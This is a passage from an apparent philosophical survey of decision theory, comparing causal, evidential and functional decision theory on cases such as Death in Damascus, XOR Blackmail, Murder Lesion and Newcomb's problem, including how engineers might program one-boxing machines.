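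Lu also compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. One watches the kicker's muscles until the last moment, while the other decides which way to dive when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. Lu thinks she should use it against the first goalkeeper but not the second, because the second has already made his choice, as Death has. Lu thinks people want to buy the coin because they mistake Death for the first kind of goalkeeper. But if the second goalkeeper's record is genuine, kickers who use the gadget against him will score about half the time, and those who don't will score about 1% of the time. The intuition that a kicker should refuse the gadget against him is no stronger than the intuition that you should buy the coin.

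### Death on Olympus

Levinstein and Soares concede in a note that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they offer a case that counts against every standard version. You can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has again predicted where you will be. If you escape him, you will live forever, which you value at $1,000. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which you value at $1,501.

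| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing Olympus is worse than going to either city. Carl, their causal decision theorist, therefore chooses one of the cities, dies there and gets nothing. Fiona reasons that Death will be wherever her decision procedure sends her, so she climbs Olympus and gets $500. EDT also recommends climbing. Levinstein and Soares know of only one version of CDT that might recommend it, Spohn's, and that version also recommends one-boxing.

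This case applies to more versions of CDT than Random Coin does, but it is much closer to Newcomb's problem. Without Damascus, the four remaining payoffs have the same structure as those in Newcomb's problem. Going to Aleppo corresponds to taking both boxes, since it is better wherever Death is. Climbing corresponds to taking one box, since it is worse in both cases but pays $500 when Death has predicted it. Two-boxers already accept that they will probably leave a million dollars behind, so losing $500 gives them no new reason to change their minds. The case that covers all standard versions of CDT therefore relies on the intuition that two-boxers reject. Random Coin is the better test, because its agent gives up a real chance of survival and no single option dominates buying the coin.

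### XOR Blackmail

Against EDT, Levinstein and Soares use a case that appeared earlier in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. He sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these is the case:

- she has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter;
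- she has termites, and she will not pay.

("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) The letter explains all this, and she has just received it.

An evidential decision theorist pays, because if she pays, the letter implies that she has no termites, and she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it implies that she has them, and she loses $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether she has termites.

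Fiona refuses too. Her calculation lets the sending of the letter depend on what her procedure returns, but holds the termites fixed, since no decision procedure puts them there. Let t be the probability that she has termites, without taking the letter into account. Levinstein and Soares calculate

U(pay) = −1,001,000t − 1,000(1 − t)

U(refuse) = −1,000,000t

so paying is worse by $1,000 whatever t is. Their equation for paying includes a mistake, because it charges her $1,000 even when no letter arrives. If her procedure returns "pay" and she has termites, the predictor doesn't write to her and she pays him nothing. The first line should therefore be −1,000,000t − 1,000(1 − t). At t = 1%, paying is worth −$10,990 and refusing −$10,000. Refusing is still better unless she is certain to have termites.

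If 1,000 people would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and ten houses in each group have termites, the predictor writes to the 990 payers without termites and collects $1,000 from each. He also writes to the ten refusers with termites and collects nothing. Both groups have the same amount of damage, but only the payers lose money to blackmail.

The best evidentialist reply is that the agent already has a letter. Among people who have one, every payer has a termite-free house and every refuser has termites, so it doesn't help her that refusers do better in the population as a whole. But this reply shows that an evidential decision theorist will want different things at different times. Before any letters go out, she too would want to bind herself to refuse, since her policy is no evidence about termites. Under the Binding Principle, which Meacham rejects, this would not count against EDT.

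Some evidentialists also rely on Eells's argument that a self-aware agent can disregard the hidden cause of her choice. Philosophers call this the tickle defense because she can feel the inclination that will lead her to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Simon Huttegger (2023) has used Skyrms's model of deliberation to develop the idea so that EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He notes that the defense may fail if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than she does. Levinstein and Soares say they chose XOR Blackmail partly because it is immune to the tickle defense.

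### Paying for better news about torture

Isaacs and Levinstein think they have a stronger case against EDT, because this one doesn't need an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, they show him a light twice and erase his memory in between. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with 90% probability and otherwise green. If it landed heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know whether it is the first or the second.

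Paying will not affect the coin, but it does affect how much a red light tells him. The easiest way to see this is to count the red lights he can expect to see:

| | If tails | If heads | Probability of torture, given a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| He never pays | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 90% |
| He pays whenever he sees red | 1.89 | 0.29 | 1.89 / 2.18 ≈ 86.7% |

By paying, he adds red lights that carry no information, so each red light becomes slightly less alarming. Under EDT, he should pay for this if he cares enough about avoiding torture. His captors will still torture him if the coin landed tails, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar, since the coin toss depends neither on his act nor on his decision procedure.

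An evidentialist might dispute the probabilities. Some philosophers hold that when John sees a red light, he learns only that he sees red at least once, which makes torture equally likely whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making one of the two lights bright and the other dim, in random order, so he can't have the same experience twice. The percentages in the table then hold on all the major views about such evidence. The tickle defense doesn't help the evidentialist either, because the probability of torture depends on what John chooses, not on any inclination he might notice beforehand.

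A more promising reply is to require that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who supposes she has decided on it. Once John supposes he has decided to pay, handing over the dollar gives him no new evidence. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that this would probably change the verdict, but they are skeptical of such requirements, which sometimes rule out every option. An evidentialist who adopts one also gives up the simple version of EDT that made one-boxing attractive.

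Both cases are good evidence against that simple version, but neither gives a causal decision theorist any reason to switch to FDT.

### Psychopath Button

Levinstein and Soares discuss two well-known cases against CDT that Andy Egan devised in 2007. In Psychopath Button, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you would much rather live with them than die, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

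Egan argues that CDT wrongly tells you to press. If you start out thinking you probably aren't a psychopath, pressing seems to have the better consequences. But Schwarz points out that a reflective agent could not *decide* to press on these grounds. By the time she did, she would think she was a psychopath, and not pressing would look much better. If she decided against pressing, she would be confident that she wasn't a psychopath, and pressing would look better. So the problem is unstable, like Death in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares agree that Joyce's account comes close to the right answer here, since its equilibrium has a high probability of not pressing.

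Causalists have other replies. Bales (2020) argues in *Intentions and instability* that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. Solomon suggests in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that considering risk aversion may make the case less troubling. Causalists can build risk aversion into their theory if they think it is rational, or explain away the intuitions it produces if they don't.

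FDT's answer depends on what psychopathy is. Levinstein and Soares think the most natural view is that a psychopath is someone disposed to do certain things in certain circumstances. On this view, an agent's decision procedure determines whether she is a psychopath, even if she was born one, because it determines what she would do. Fiona reasons that if she pressed the button, she would be a psychopath, so she doesn't press it.

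The answer comes from the account of psychopathy rather than from this attractive explanation. In a note, Levinstein and Soares allow that psychopathy might instead influence behavior by bypassing the agent's reasoning. Fiona would then hold fixed whether she is a psychopath, and she would press the button if she thought it unlikely enough that she was one.

### Murder Lesion

Egan's other case involves a condition of this kind. Levinstein and Soares use Joyce's version, in which you are aiming a gun at a despot. Shooting and hitting him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

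At first you think you have a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and CDT favors it. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so as you become more inclined to shoot, you become more confident that you will miss. Shooting and not shooting are equally good when the probability that you have the lesion reaches 25%.

Egan thinks it is plainly irrational to shoot, and that CDT is mistaken because it tells you to. Armendt replies that CDT endorses shooting only while you believe you would probably hit. The intuition that you should refrain comes from one further step, when you realize that someone about to shoot probably has the lesion. CDT then endorses refraining too. After another step, you realize that someone about to refrain probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks better again. Armendt thinks Egan stops the deliberation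 at an arbitrary point and compares CDT's earlier advice with beliefs the agent formed later.

This is a good answer to Egan, but Levinstein and Soares object instead that causal decision theorists who reach the equilibrium do predictably worse than people who never shoot. If nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who doesn't lacks it, a causal decision theorist will shoot about 25% of the time, for an average payoff of −7.5. (Levinstein and Soares say the 25% holds however strong the correlation is, but with Joyce's numbers the probability of shooting at equilibrium is about 32%.) Armendt's reply doesn't meet this objection, because an agent can act on her current beliefs at every step and still do badly on average.

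Levinstein and Soares argue that Fiona can't model the case by simply intervening on her decision procedure instead of her act, though this might seem to make FDT give the same answer as CDT. FDT always returns the same output for the same inputs, so a lesion can't change what it returns. If the lesion influences her act, it must do so by some other route, which the story leaves out.

Levinstein and Soares therefore propose a model in which everyone has one of two algorithms. Both override FDT's advice with probability y, but one then shoots and the other abstains. People with the lesion are more likely to have the algorithm that shoots. FDT's advice makes a difference only when it isn't overridden, and in those cases the chance of a lesion is still 20%. Advising her to shoot is then worth 2 in each of those cases, or 2 − 2y overall, so FDT recommends shooting.

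Their answer is consistent, but they have partly rewritten the problem. If everyone in the population had these algorithms and FDT advised them to shoot, no value of y would give Joyce's shooting rates of 80% with the lesion and 10% without it, because FDT's advice would have to be overridden 110% of the time. The rates are possible if FDT advises abstaining, with y at 90%, or if the figures describe people who decide in some other way. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the story can be filled in differently, with different right answers, though they know of no version that creates a problem for FDT.

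Levinstein and Soares also accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists explain why two-boxers end up poorer in almost the same way. The difference must be that the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision procedure and the lesion doesn't, which is the assumption the cases were supposed to support.

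### Does any other theory get these cases right?

Someone can agree with all of these verdicts without accepting FDT. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive theory, which tells an agent to follow the strategy that was best by her initial probabilities, gives the same advice as FDT in nearly every case. The table assumes that, by those probabilities, following a strategy of shooting is evidence of having the lesion.

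| Case | CDT with deliberation | EDT | Cohesive theory, evidential | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay or flee | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Random Coin | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Death on Olympus | Either city | Climb | Climb | Climb |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Torture | Don't pay | Pay | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Psychopath Button | Probably don't press | Don't press | Don't press | Don't press, if psychopathy is a disposition |
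| Murder Lesion | Shoot or abstain | Abstain | Abstain | Shoot, on the authors' version |

Cohesive theory recommends against paying in XOR Blackmail and Torture without referring to algorithms. Given the agent's initial probabilities, a strategy of paying isn't evidence about the termites or the coin, so it only costs her money. In the three cases involving Death, her strategy is evidence of where he will be, which is enough to produce the answers Levinstein and Soares want. These five cases therefore support judging a policy by the agent's probabilities before she received the evidence at least as much as they support subjunctive dependence.

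To support FDT over cohesive theory, defenders of FDT need a case in which an agent's strategy is correlated with something that doesn't depend on her reasoning, and most people agree that she should ignore the correlation. Murder Lesion is the only case here of roughly that kind, and it is a poor test because Egan and the people he consulted thought it clearly irrational to shoot, while FDT recommends shooting once Levinstein and Soares have specified how the lesion works. The older story in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer suits FDT better, since many people agree that you may as well smoke. But causal decision theorists have used that story for decades to argue for CDT, and an evidentialist can answer it with the tickle defense.

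## The opposing view, that a choice is judged when it is made

Many philosophers think a choice should be judged by what the agent believes, wants and can do when she makes it. On this view, no plan-based theory gives her a reason to leave the $1,000 behind, even if it handles cases involving blackmail letters and meetings with Death well. These philosophers can agree that one-boxing was part of the best plan, and even that she would be lucky to be the sort of person who carries it out, but they deny that this gives her any reason to take only one box once the predictor has filled the boxes.

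Suppose she has a friend who wants her to get as much money as possible and who can see into the opaque box. Whether or not the million is there, the friend hopes she will take both boxes. So she knows, without asking, that the friend would advise her to take both. What she would have planned last week doesn't change this advice, because a plan can't put money in the box now.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

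One-boxers object that people who reason this way usually leave with $1,000. Their opponents answer that the best disposition may be one that leads to irrational acts. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) defends this possibility with a case he took from Thomas Schelling and had already used in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. If the man gives in, the robber may kill the whole family anyway to avoid being caught. But the man has a drug that will make him temporarily insane. He takes it because the robber will then see that threats are useless and that the man is in no state to call the police, and will probably leave. Before the robber goes, the man acts irrationally, beating his children because he loves them and burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

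Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit thinks burning the manuscripts obviously wasn't. Gauthier objected that the crazy behavior is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit therefore adds to the example that the robber watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man's later acts only do harm. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. The man had good reason to make himself act irrationally, but that doesn't make the acts rational.

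The man can't avoid acting irrationally here, since refusing the drug would have been irrational too. Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* that this is no objection to a theory of rationality. Sometimes the best thing a person can do is make himself act irrationally later, and a theory that implies this is right about his situation.

Causal decision theorists treat Newcomb's problem the same way. Someone who hears about the boxes on Monday should turn herself into a one-boxer if she can, even though taking one box on Wednesday will be irrational. For someone who could have prepared and didn't, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *nonconditional* rationality, which takes account of how her past mistakes influenced what she does now, from *conditional* rationality, which takes her circumstances as given. Two-boxing is rational in the conditional sense, even if she should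 have prepared. An agent who first hears of the predictor on Wednesday had no chance to prepare, so she made no mistake by not doing so.

Schwarz gives a starker example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this advice is insane. You would have been better off as someone who refuses, but as he points out, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also admits that neither side can prove its judgment from premises the other accepts.

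### What a bound agent decides

If a rational agent binds herself on Monday to take one box on Wednesday, then on Schwarz's view she is by Wednesday an automaton carrying out Monday's decision. Her behavior therefore doesn't show that anyone can rationally *decide* to take one box. Gauthier's toxin drinker is in a similar position. He decides in the evening to be strapped to a couch with a timer, but he doesn't decide to drink when the toxin runs into his mouth the next morning.

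Schwarz then considers people who get no warning. Perhaps everyone should bind themselves now to take one box in any Newcomb problem they meet, or, more generally, to make whatever choices successful agents are disposed to make. Someone who adopts the general version can still deliberate, by asking which acts go with a disposition to do well. Schwarz thinks this idea leads to FDT, to the cohesive theory that Meacham considers, and to a "disposition-based decision theory" by Justin Fisher. But he doubts that an agent can know she would gain by changing herself in this way, since she might instead meet a predictor who rewards two-boxers.

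Schwarz is right that the bound agent's behavior doesn't support one-boxing as a decision. But this doesn't show that a deliberate one-boxer is irrational. McClennen's resolute chooser hasn't bound herself. She is free to reconsider on Wednesday, and she decides to carry out her plan. To criticize her, Schwarz needs a further premise, which McClennen denies, that anyone who really decides on Wednesday should consider only what her options will bring about from then on.

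### Allies who disagree about the opaque box

Someone who isn't a causal decision theorist can still accept the premise that a choice is judged when it is made. An evidential decision theorist also evaluates her act by her beliefs at the time, and when the boxes are transparent she takes both. She may wish she had been a one-boxer, but she doesn't think the wish gives her a reason to take only one box.

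The evidentialist disagrees with the causalist when the box is opaque, because her choice is then evidence about what is inside. Awkwardly for her, she knows that she would take both boxes if she learned what the friend who can see into the box knows, whatever it was, yet without learning it she takes one. Her best answer is that she has to act on her own evidence, not her friend's. Whether or not this is convincing, her reason for one-boxing is about the present and doesn't involve a plan.

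Spencer and Wells reject both standard theories but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In one of their counterexamples to CDT, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who likes to frustrate people has put $100 in the boxes. He put it all in B if he expected her to take A, all in A if he expected her to take B, and $50 in each if he expected her to take the envelope. The causal expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But whichever box she takes will probably be empty. Spencer and Wells say she is rationally required to take the envelope.

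They think Newcomb's problem is different because of what the agent can know about the *actual value* of her options, meaning the value of the outcome each would really lead to. With the frustrating predictor, she knows that one of the boxes would get her more than $40, but she doesn't know which. In Newcomb's problem, she can work out that taking both boxes would get her exactly $1,000 more than taking one. So even a good argument against CDT doesn't by itself show that she should let a plan guide her choice.

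### When does a disposition have to be useful?

Gauthier refuses to separate acts from dispositions, because he counts an act as rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it. Parfit replies by asking when the disposition has to be useful. On Gauthier's revised view, the agent needs reason to believe that acquiring the disposition has made her life go better.

Parfit adjusts his coconut story to test the revision. Suppose that my disposition to ignore threats once saved my life, and that you now threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so if I give you the coconut I will soon be free. Acquiring the disposition made my life go better, so on the revised view I should keep the coconut and die. Yet Gauthier must agree that it would be rational for me to lose the disposition now if I could. Parfit concludes that it can't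 also be rational for me to act on it.

Gauthier could instead require that *having* the disposition make the agent's life go better when she acts. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines his defense of keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, some could secretly break their word and would do better without the disposition, if only for a few minutes.

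The same problem arises for one-boxing. A disposition to take one box is useful on Tuesday, when the predictor makes its forecast. On Wednesday, an agent who sees the million would get $1,000 more if she could lose the disposition long enough to pick up the second box. So she should take one box under Gauthier's revised view, but both under the version that survives the coconut story. To defend one-boxing in this way, Gauthier must hold that a past benefit can justify a present cost, which his opponents deny.

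Parfit also reports an objection from Shelly Kagan to Gauthier's early argument. Gauthier started from the standard theory of self-interest, argued that it implies we should believe his own theory instead, and concluded that his theory is true. Kagan objects that the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, its implications are no evidence for Gauthier's. The same objection works against anyone who argues that CDT must be wrong about Wednesday because it recommends becoming a one-boxer on Monday. It doesn't work against Gauthier's later view, which rejects the standard theory from the start. Parfit suspects that this later view still confuses two kinds of reason to believe a theory, that believing it would be good for us and that it is likely to be true.

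### Predicting the deliberation itself

Defenders of FDT can agree with Parfit about the robber. They don't think an act is rational just because it comes from a useful disposition. The robber leaves because he saw the man take the drug, and he would leave whatever the man concluded about burning the manuscripts. So FDT supports taking the drug but not burning the manuscripts.

In Newcomb's problem, they say, the predictor has modeled the same deliberation that the agent goes through on Wednesday. She can't keep a one-boxing disposition while deciding to take both boxes, because being disposed to take one box means reasoning in a way that ends with taking one. The questions "What should I be disposed to do?" and "What should I do now?" therefore have the same answer. Fiona, who follows FDT, also differs from Schwarz's automaton in that she works out what to do when she is in front of the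 boxes. The predictor was right about her because he anticipated how she would work it out.

A two-boxer can accept this description of the predictor and still take both boxes. Even if the agent's reasoning on Wednesday matches the predictor's model step by step, the predictor consulted the model on Tuesday, and reaching a different conclusion on Wednesday would not empty the box. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* therefore asks FDT's defenders for an argument against distinguishing beneficial dispositions from rational acts, and says that without one they are assuming what they need to prove.

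The twin prisoner's dilemma is probably the one-boxers' best argument. Nobody in it rewards a disposition or needs to commit in advance. The agent and her exact copy are both choosing now, and she knows that they will do the same thing. It seems strange to tell her that cooperating would be irrational but useful. But a causalist can still say that she doesn't control her copy's choice, and Newcomb's predictor may be much less like her than an exact copy is.

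### Are the two sides answering different questions?

The two sides may only seem to disagree. A *criterion of rightness* specifies what makes a choice rational, while a *decision procedure* is a method for making choices. A causal decision theorist can hold that an act is rational only if it has the best expected effects, and also that people would get better effects by following some other rule than by applying that criterion to every choice. William MacAskill suggests in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's defenders are mostly looking for the best decision procedure. If so, he thinks it is odd for them to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, which are criteria for assessing acts.

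A more sympathetic version of this proposal interprets FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that committing oneself in advance can be useful. So a person could make one very general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. She would then pay the driver who rescued her from the desert, take one box, and refuse to pay blackmailers. She might think of this as loyalty to her past self. She wouldn't need to believe that her choice determines anything in the past, or that paying the driver is rational once she is home.

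This interpretation makes FDT's advice easier to understand, and a causalist can accept much of it, but the two theories still disagree. A causal decision theorist makes the commitment for its effects, and the commitment can affect only later forecasts. If a predictor studied her last year, she has no causal reason to let the commitment cover that predictor's boxes. An agent who follows FDT takes one box from that predictor too, if the predictor modeled her reasoning. The difference may hardly matter for human beings, since probably no one has ever modeled a person closely enough to foresee such a commitment. But in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has no warning, and the difference determines what she should do.

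It is also unclear what kind of commitment this would be. If it prevents her from reconsidering, Schwarz will say she has stopped making decisions in these cases, and if it doesn't, a causalist will advise her to reconsider.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to choices as well as to procedures and commitments. They call it "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" in their subtitle, and they think Fiona chooses correctly when she takes one box. The post *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, and that someone who only wants to know how to program an AI shouldn't claim to have a better decision theory. A response to the LessWrong copy of the post objects that this wins the argument by definition. The objection is reasonable, because a definition can't determine whether a wise decision takes account of what a predictor foresaw. But the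 post is right that advice about programming an agent doesn't automatically apply to the agent's own choices.

### Building a machine that takes one box

Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cared about the question of design because they wanted a theory that would suit artificial agents. Causal decision theorists can agree with them on that question in many cases.

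Suppose an engineer who accepts CDT is programming a machine on Monday. A predictor with 99% accuracy will read the code and fill the boxes on Tuesday, and the machine will choose on Wednesday. A one-boxing program has an expected payoff of $990,000 and a two-boxing program $11,000. Because her choice of program influences the prediction, she installs the one-boxing program. On Wednesday she can believe that the machine is wasting $1,000 by one-boxing and still be glad she built it that way.

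An artificial agent that follows CDT and can rewrite its own code has the same reason to change itself. The program it would write, sometimes called "Son of CDT", would not be an FDT agent. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday and will face two predictors, each 99% accurate. One reads the new code on Tuesday. The other studied the agent on Sunday and worked out how it would rewrite itself. Nothing the agent does on Monday can influence Sunday's forecast, so a successor that takes both of the Sunday predictor's boxes will get $1,000 more than one that leaves the $1,000 behind. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes one box from the Tuesday predictor and both from the Sunday predictor.

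| When the predictor made the forecast | Successor designed under CDT | Successor designed under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday, from the new code | One box, worth $990,000 | One box, worth $990,000 |
| On Sunday, by modeling the agent's reasoning about what to write | Both boxes, worth $11,000 | One box, worth $990,000 |

The engineer is in the same position if a predictor foresaw her design before she chose it. She would program the machine to take both boxes from that predictor, but only one from a predictor who had waited to read the code.

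One-boxers find it arbitrary for a machine to treat identical boxes differently depending on whether someone made the forecast before or after a certain Monday. A causalist can answer that the choice of program began to have effects on that Monday. One-boxers may also object that an agent following CDT would choose to stop following it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. He argues that a self-effacing theory may still be the best one, because whether a theory is correct doesn't depend on whether it is useful to believe.

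In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes building an agent that still follows CDT but cares about different things. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. If each prisoner cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimize the total. Staying silent makes the total two years or ten, depending on what her twin does, while confessing makes it ten either way. Staying silent is therefore never worse and may be much better, even for a causal decision theorist. Similarly, an agent with enough pride will prefer exposing a blackmailer to paying him, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone.

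These values also have drawbacks. A proud agent will ruin herself to spite a blackmailer even if he never tried to predict what she would do. Schwarz's machine would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. A commenter on Schwarz's post about binding thinks they arise constantly, because people decide whom to trust by judging character. The reply in another comment is that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cases of trust may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem.

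Schwarz's claim is harder to defend for software. Other agents can read a program's code or run it to see what it will do, and a programmer can put two exact copies into a prisoner's dilemma. An engineer who accepts CDT can prepare for many of these situations by making the copies care about each other, or by installing a one-boxing program before anyone reads the code. But she has no causal reason to make her machine take one box from a predictor who predicted her design before she started work.

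## Does the greater success of one-boxers show that one-boxing is rational?

Engineers who accept CDT would often build machines that take one box, because those machines make more money. One-boxers think the money also counts against two-boxing as a choice, because they expect people who choose rationally to end up richer.

A crude version of this success argument says that the rational choice is the one with the highest expected return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that this assumes what it is meant to prove, because the expected return on an act is just the value that EDT assigns to it. He thinks one-boxers should argue from the best explanation of their success:

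1. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer, on average, than people who take both.
2. The best explanation is that one-boxers choose rationally and two-boxers don't.
3. So one-boxing is rational and two-boxing is not.

Both sides accept the first premise, so the dispute is about the explanation.

### Riches for the irrational

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, a two-boxer, answers that he never had a choice about the million. His opaque box was already empty when he chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The predictor had foreseen who would choose irrationally and paid them in advance.

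Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could make a bad theory look good. Followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, would get rich if a predictor gave money only to them. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to whether people will take one box, not to how they decide. Greene makes the same point, and thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem.

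Lewis also asks whether one-boxers must agree that a good enough predictor *could* make irrational people rich. He concludes that evidentialists needn't. No predictor can announce and carry out a policy of leaving a million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, which makes it rational under EDT. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT isn't indifferent after all.

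Lewis calls the dispute a standoff because evidentialists can consistently deny that anyone can openly reward irrationality, while causalists can consistently say that Newcomb's predictor does so.

### Unequal opportunities

Wells explains why two-boxers end up poorer with a variant he calls Bluecomb, in which a reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is far richer, but he wastes $1,000 a month, and Green couldn't have done better. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. Wells thinks this property is like blue eyes, and that one-boxers do better because they more often get the opportunity to win a million.

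But the neural property may differ from eye color in an important way. Green's eyes would be green whatever he concluded about the boxes, whereas the scan might be detecting the reasoning that leads people to take both. Wells treats the property as part of the agent's circumstances because nothing the agent does now can causally influence it.

Adam Bales also rejects the success argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A fair comparison would be between agents whose circumstances differ only in what they choose and in what their choices make a difference to. The two sides disagree about what a choice makes a difference to, and so about which people to compare:

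| People compared | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a full opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those with an empty opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Everyone, with a 99% accurate predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 |

On the causal view, a choice makes a difference only to what it causes, so we should compare people whose boxes have the same contents, and two-boxers do better. If a choice also makes a difference to an accurate forecast of it, we should compare everyone, and one-boxers do better. The success argument therefore works only for someone who has already rejected the causal view, which Wells's reply depends on.

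In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people *create* in the long run, not how much they have. Two-boxing creates $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box contains. Causal decision theorists can therefore also link rationality to wealth, but one-boxers will dispute what counts as creating it.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* uses a debate about free will to attack the appeal to opportunity. In a Frankfurt case, a man does something for his own reasons, while a bystander stands ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. The bystander never has to step in. Many philosophers say the man had no opportunity to do anything else, and the paper argues that anyone who says this can't use the appeal to opportunity in Newcomb's problem. The reason is presumably that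 the man could have acted differently if we hold fixed that the bystander does nothing, so to deny him the opportunity, we have to let the bystander's behavior vary with his decision. If we let the predictor's behavior vary in the same way, two-boxers did have a chance at the million. A causalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that the man did have an opportunity to act differently.

### A success argument against EDT

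Wells thinks success is good evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, and he uses such a case against EDT. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is obviously better, because you gain $1,000 on average instead of losing $2,000.

Wells then adds a predictor who forecasts your choice and controls a light. He turns it on if the box holds the check and he expects you to take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and he expects you to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set the light. You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, an evidentialist who looks will assign these values:

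| | Take the box for free | Pay $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

When the light is on, for example, an evidentialist sees paying as a sure sign that the box holds the check, while taking it for free leaves a one-third chance that it holds the invoice. She knows in advance that she would pay for the box whatever she saw, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. The same fair coin determines what is in a causalist's box, but he looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

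*Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, a reply to Wells, argues that his example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. Even if Wells is right, his case gives no reason to prefer CDT to FDT. The contents of the box don't depend on anyone's decision procedure, so Fiona, who follows FDT, also looks at the light and takes the box for free. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the torture case reveals a flaw in using the success argument to defend EDT, but that case gives no reason to prefer CDT to FDT either, because Fiona keeps her dollar there too.

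### Greene's experiments

Greene doesn't use the success argument to defend EDT either, because evidentialists do badly in Transparent Newcomb. He wants a "success-first" theory, whose followers do well in both versions of Newcomb's problem and in other cases. He takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people in separate rooms to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and random answers would match half the time. Most people said "heads", so they matched much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule available is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

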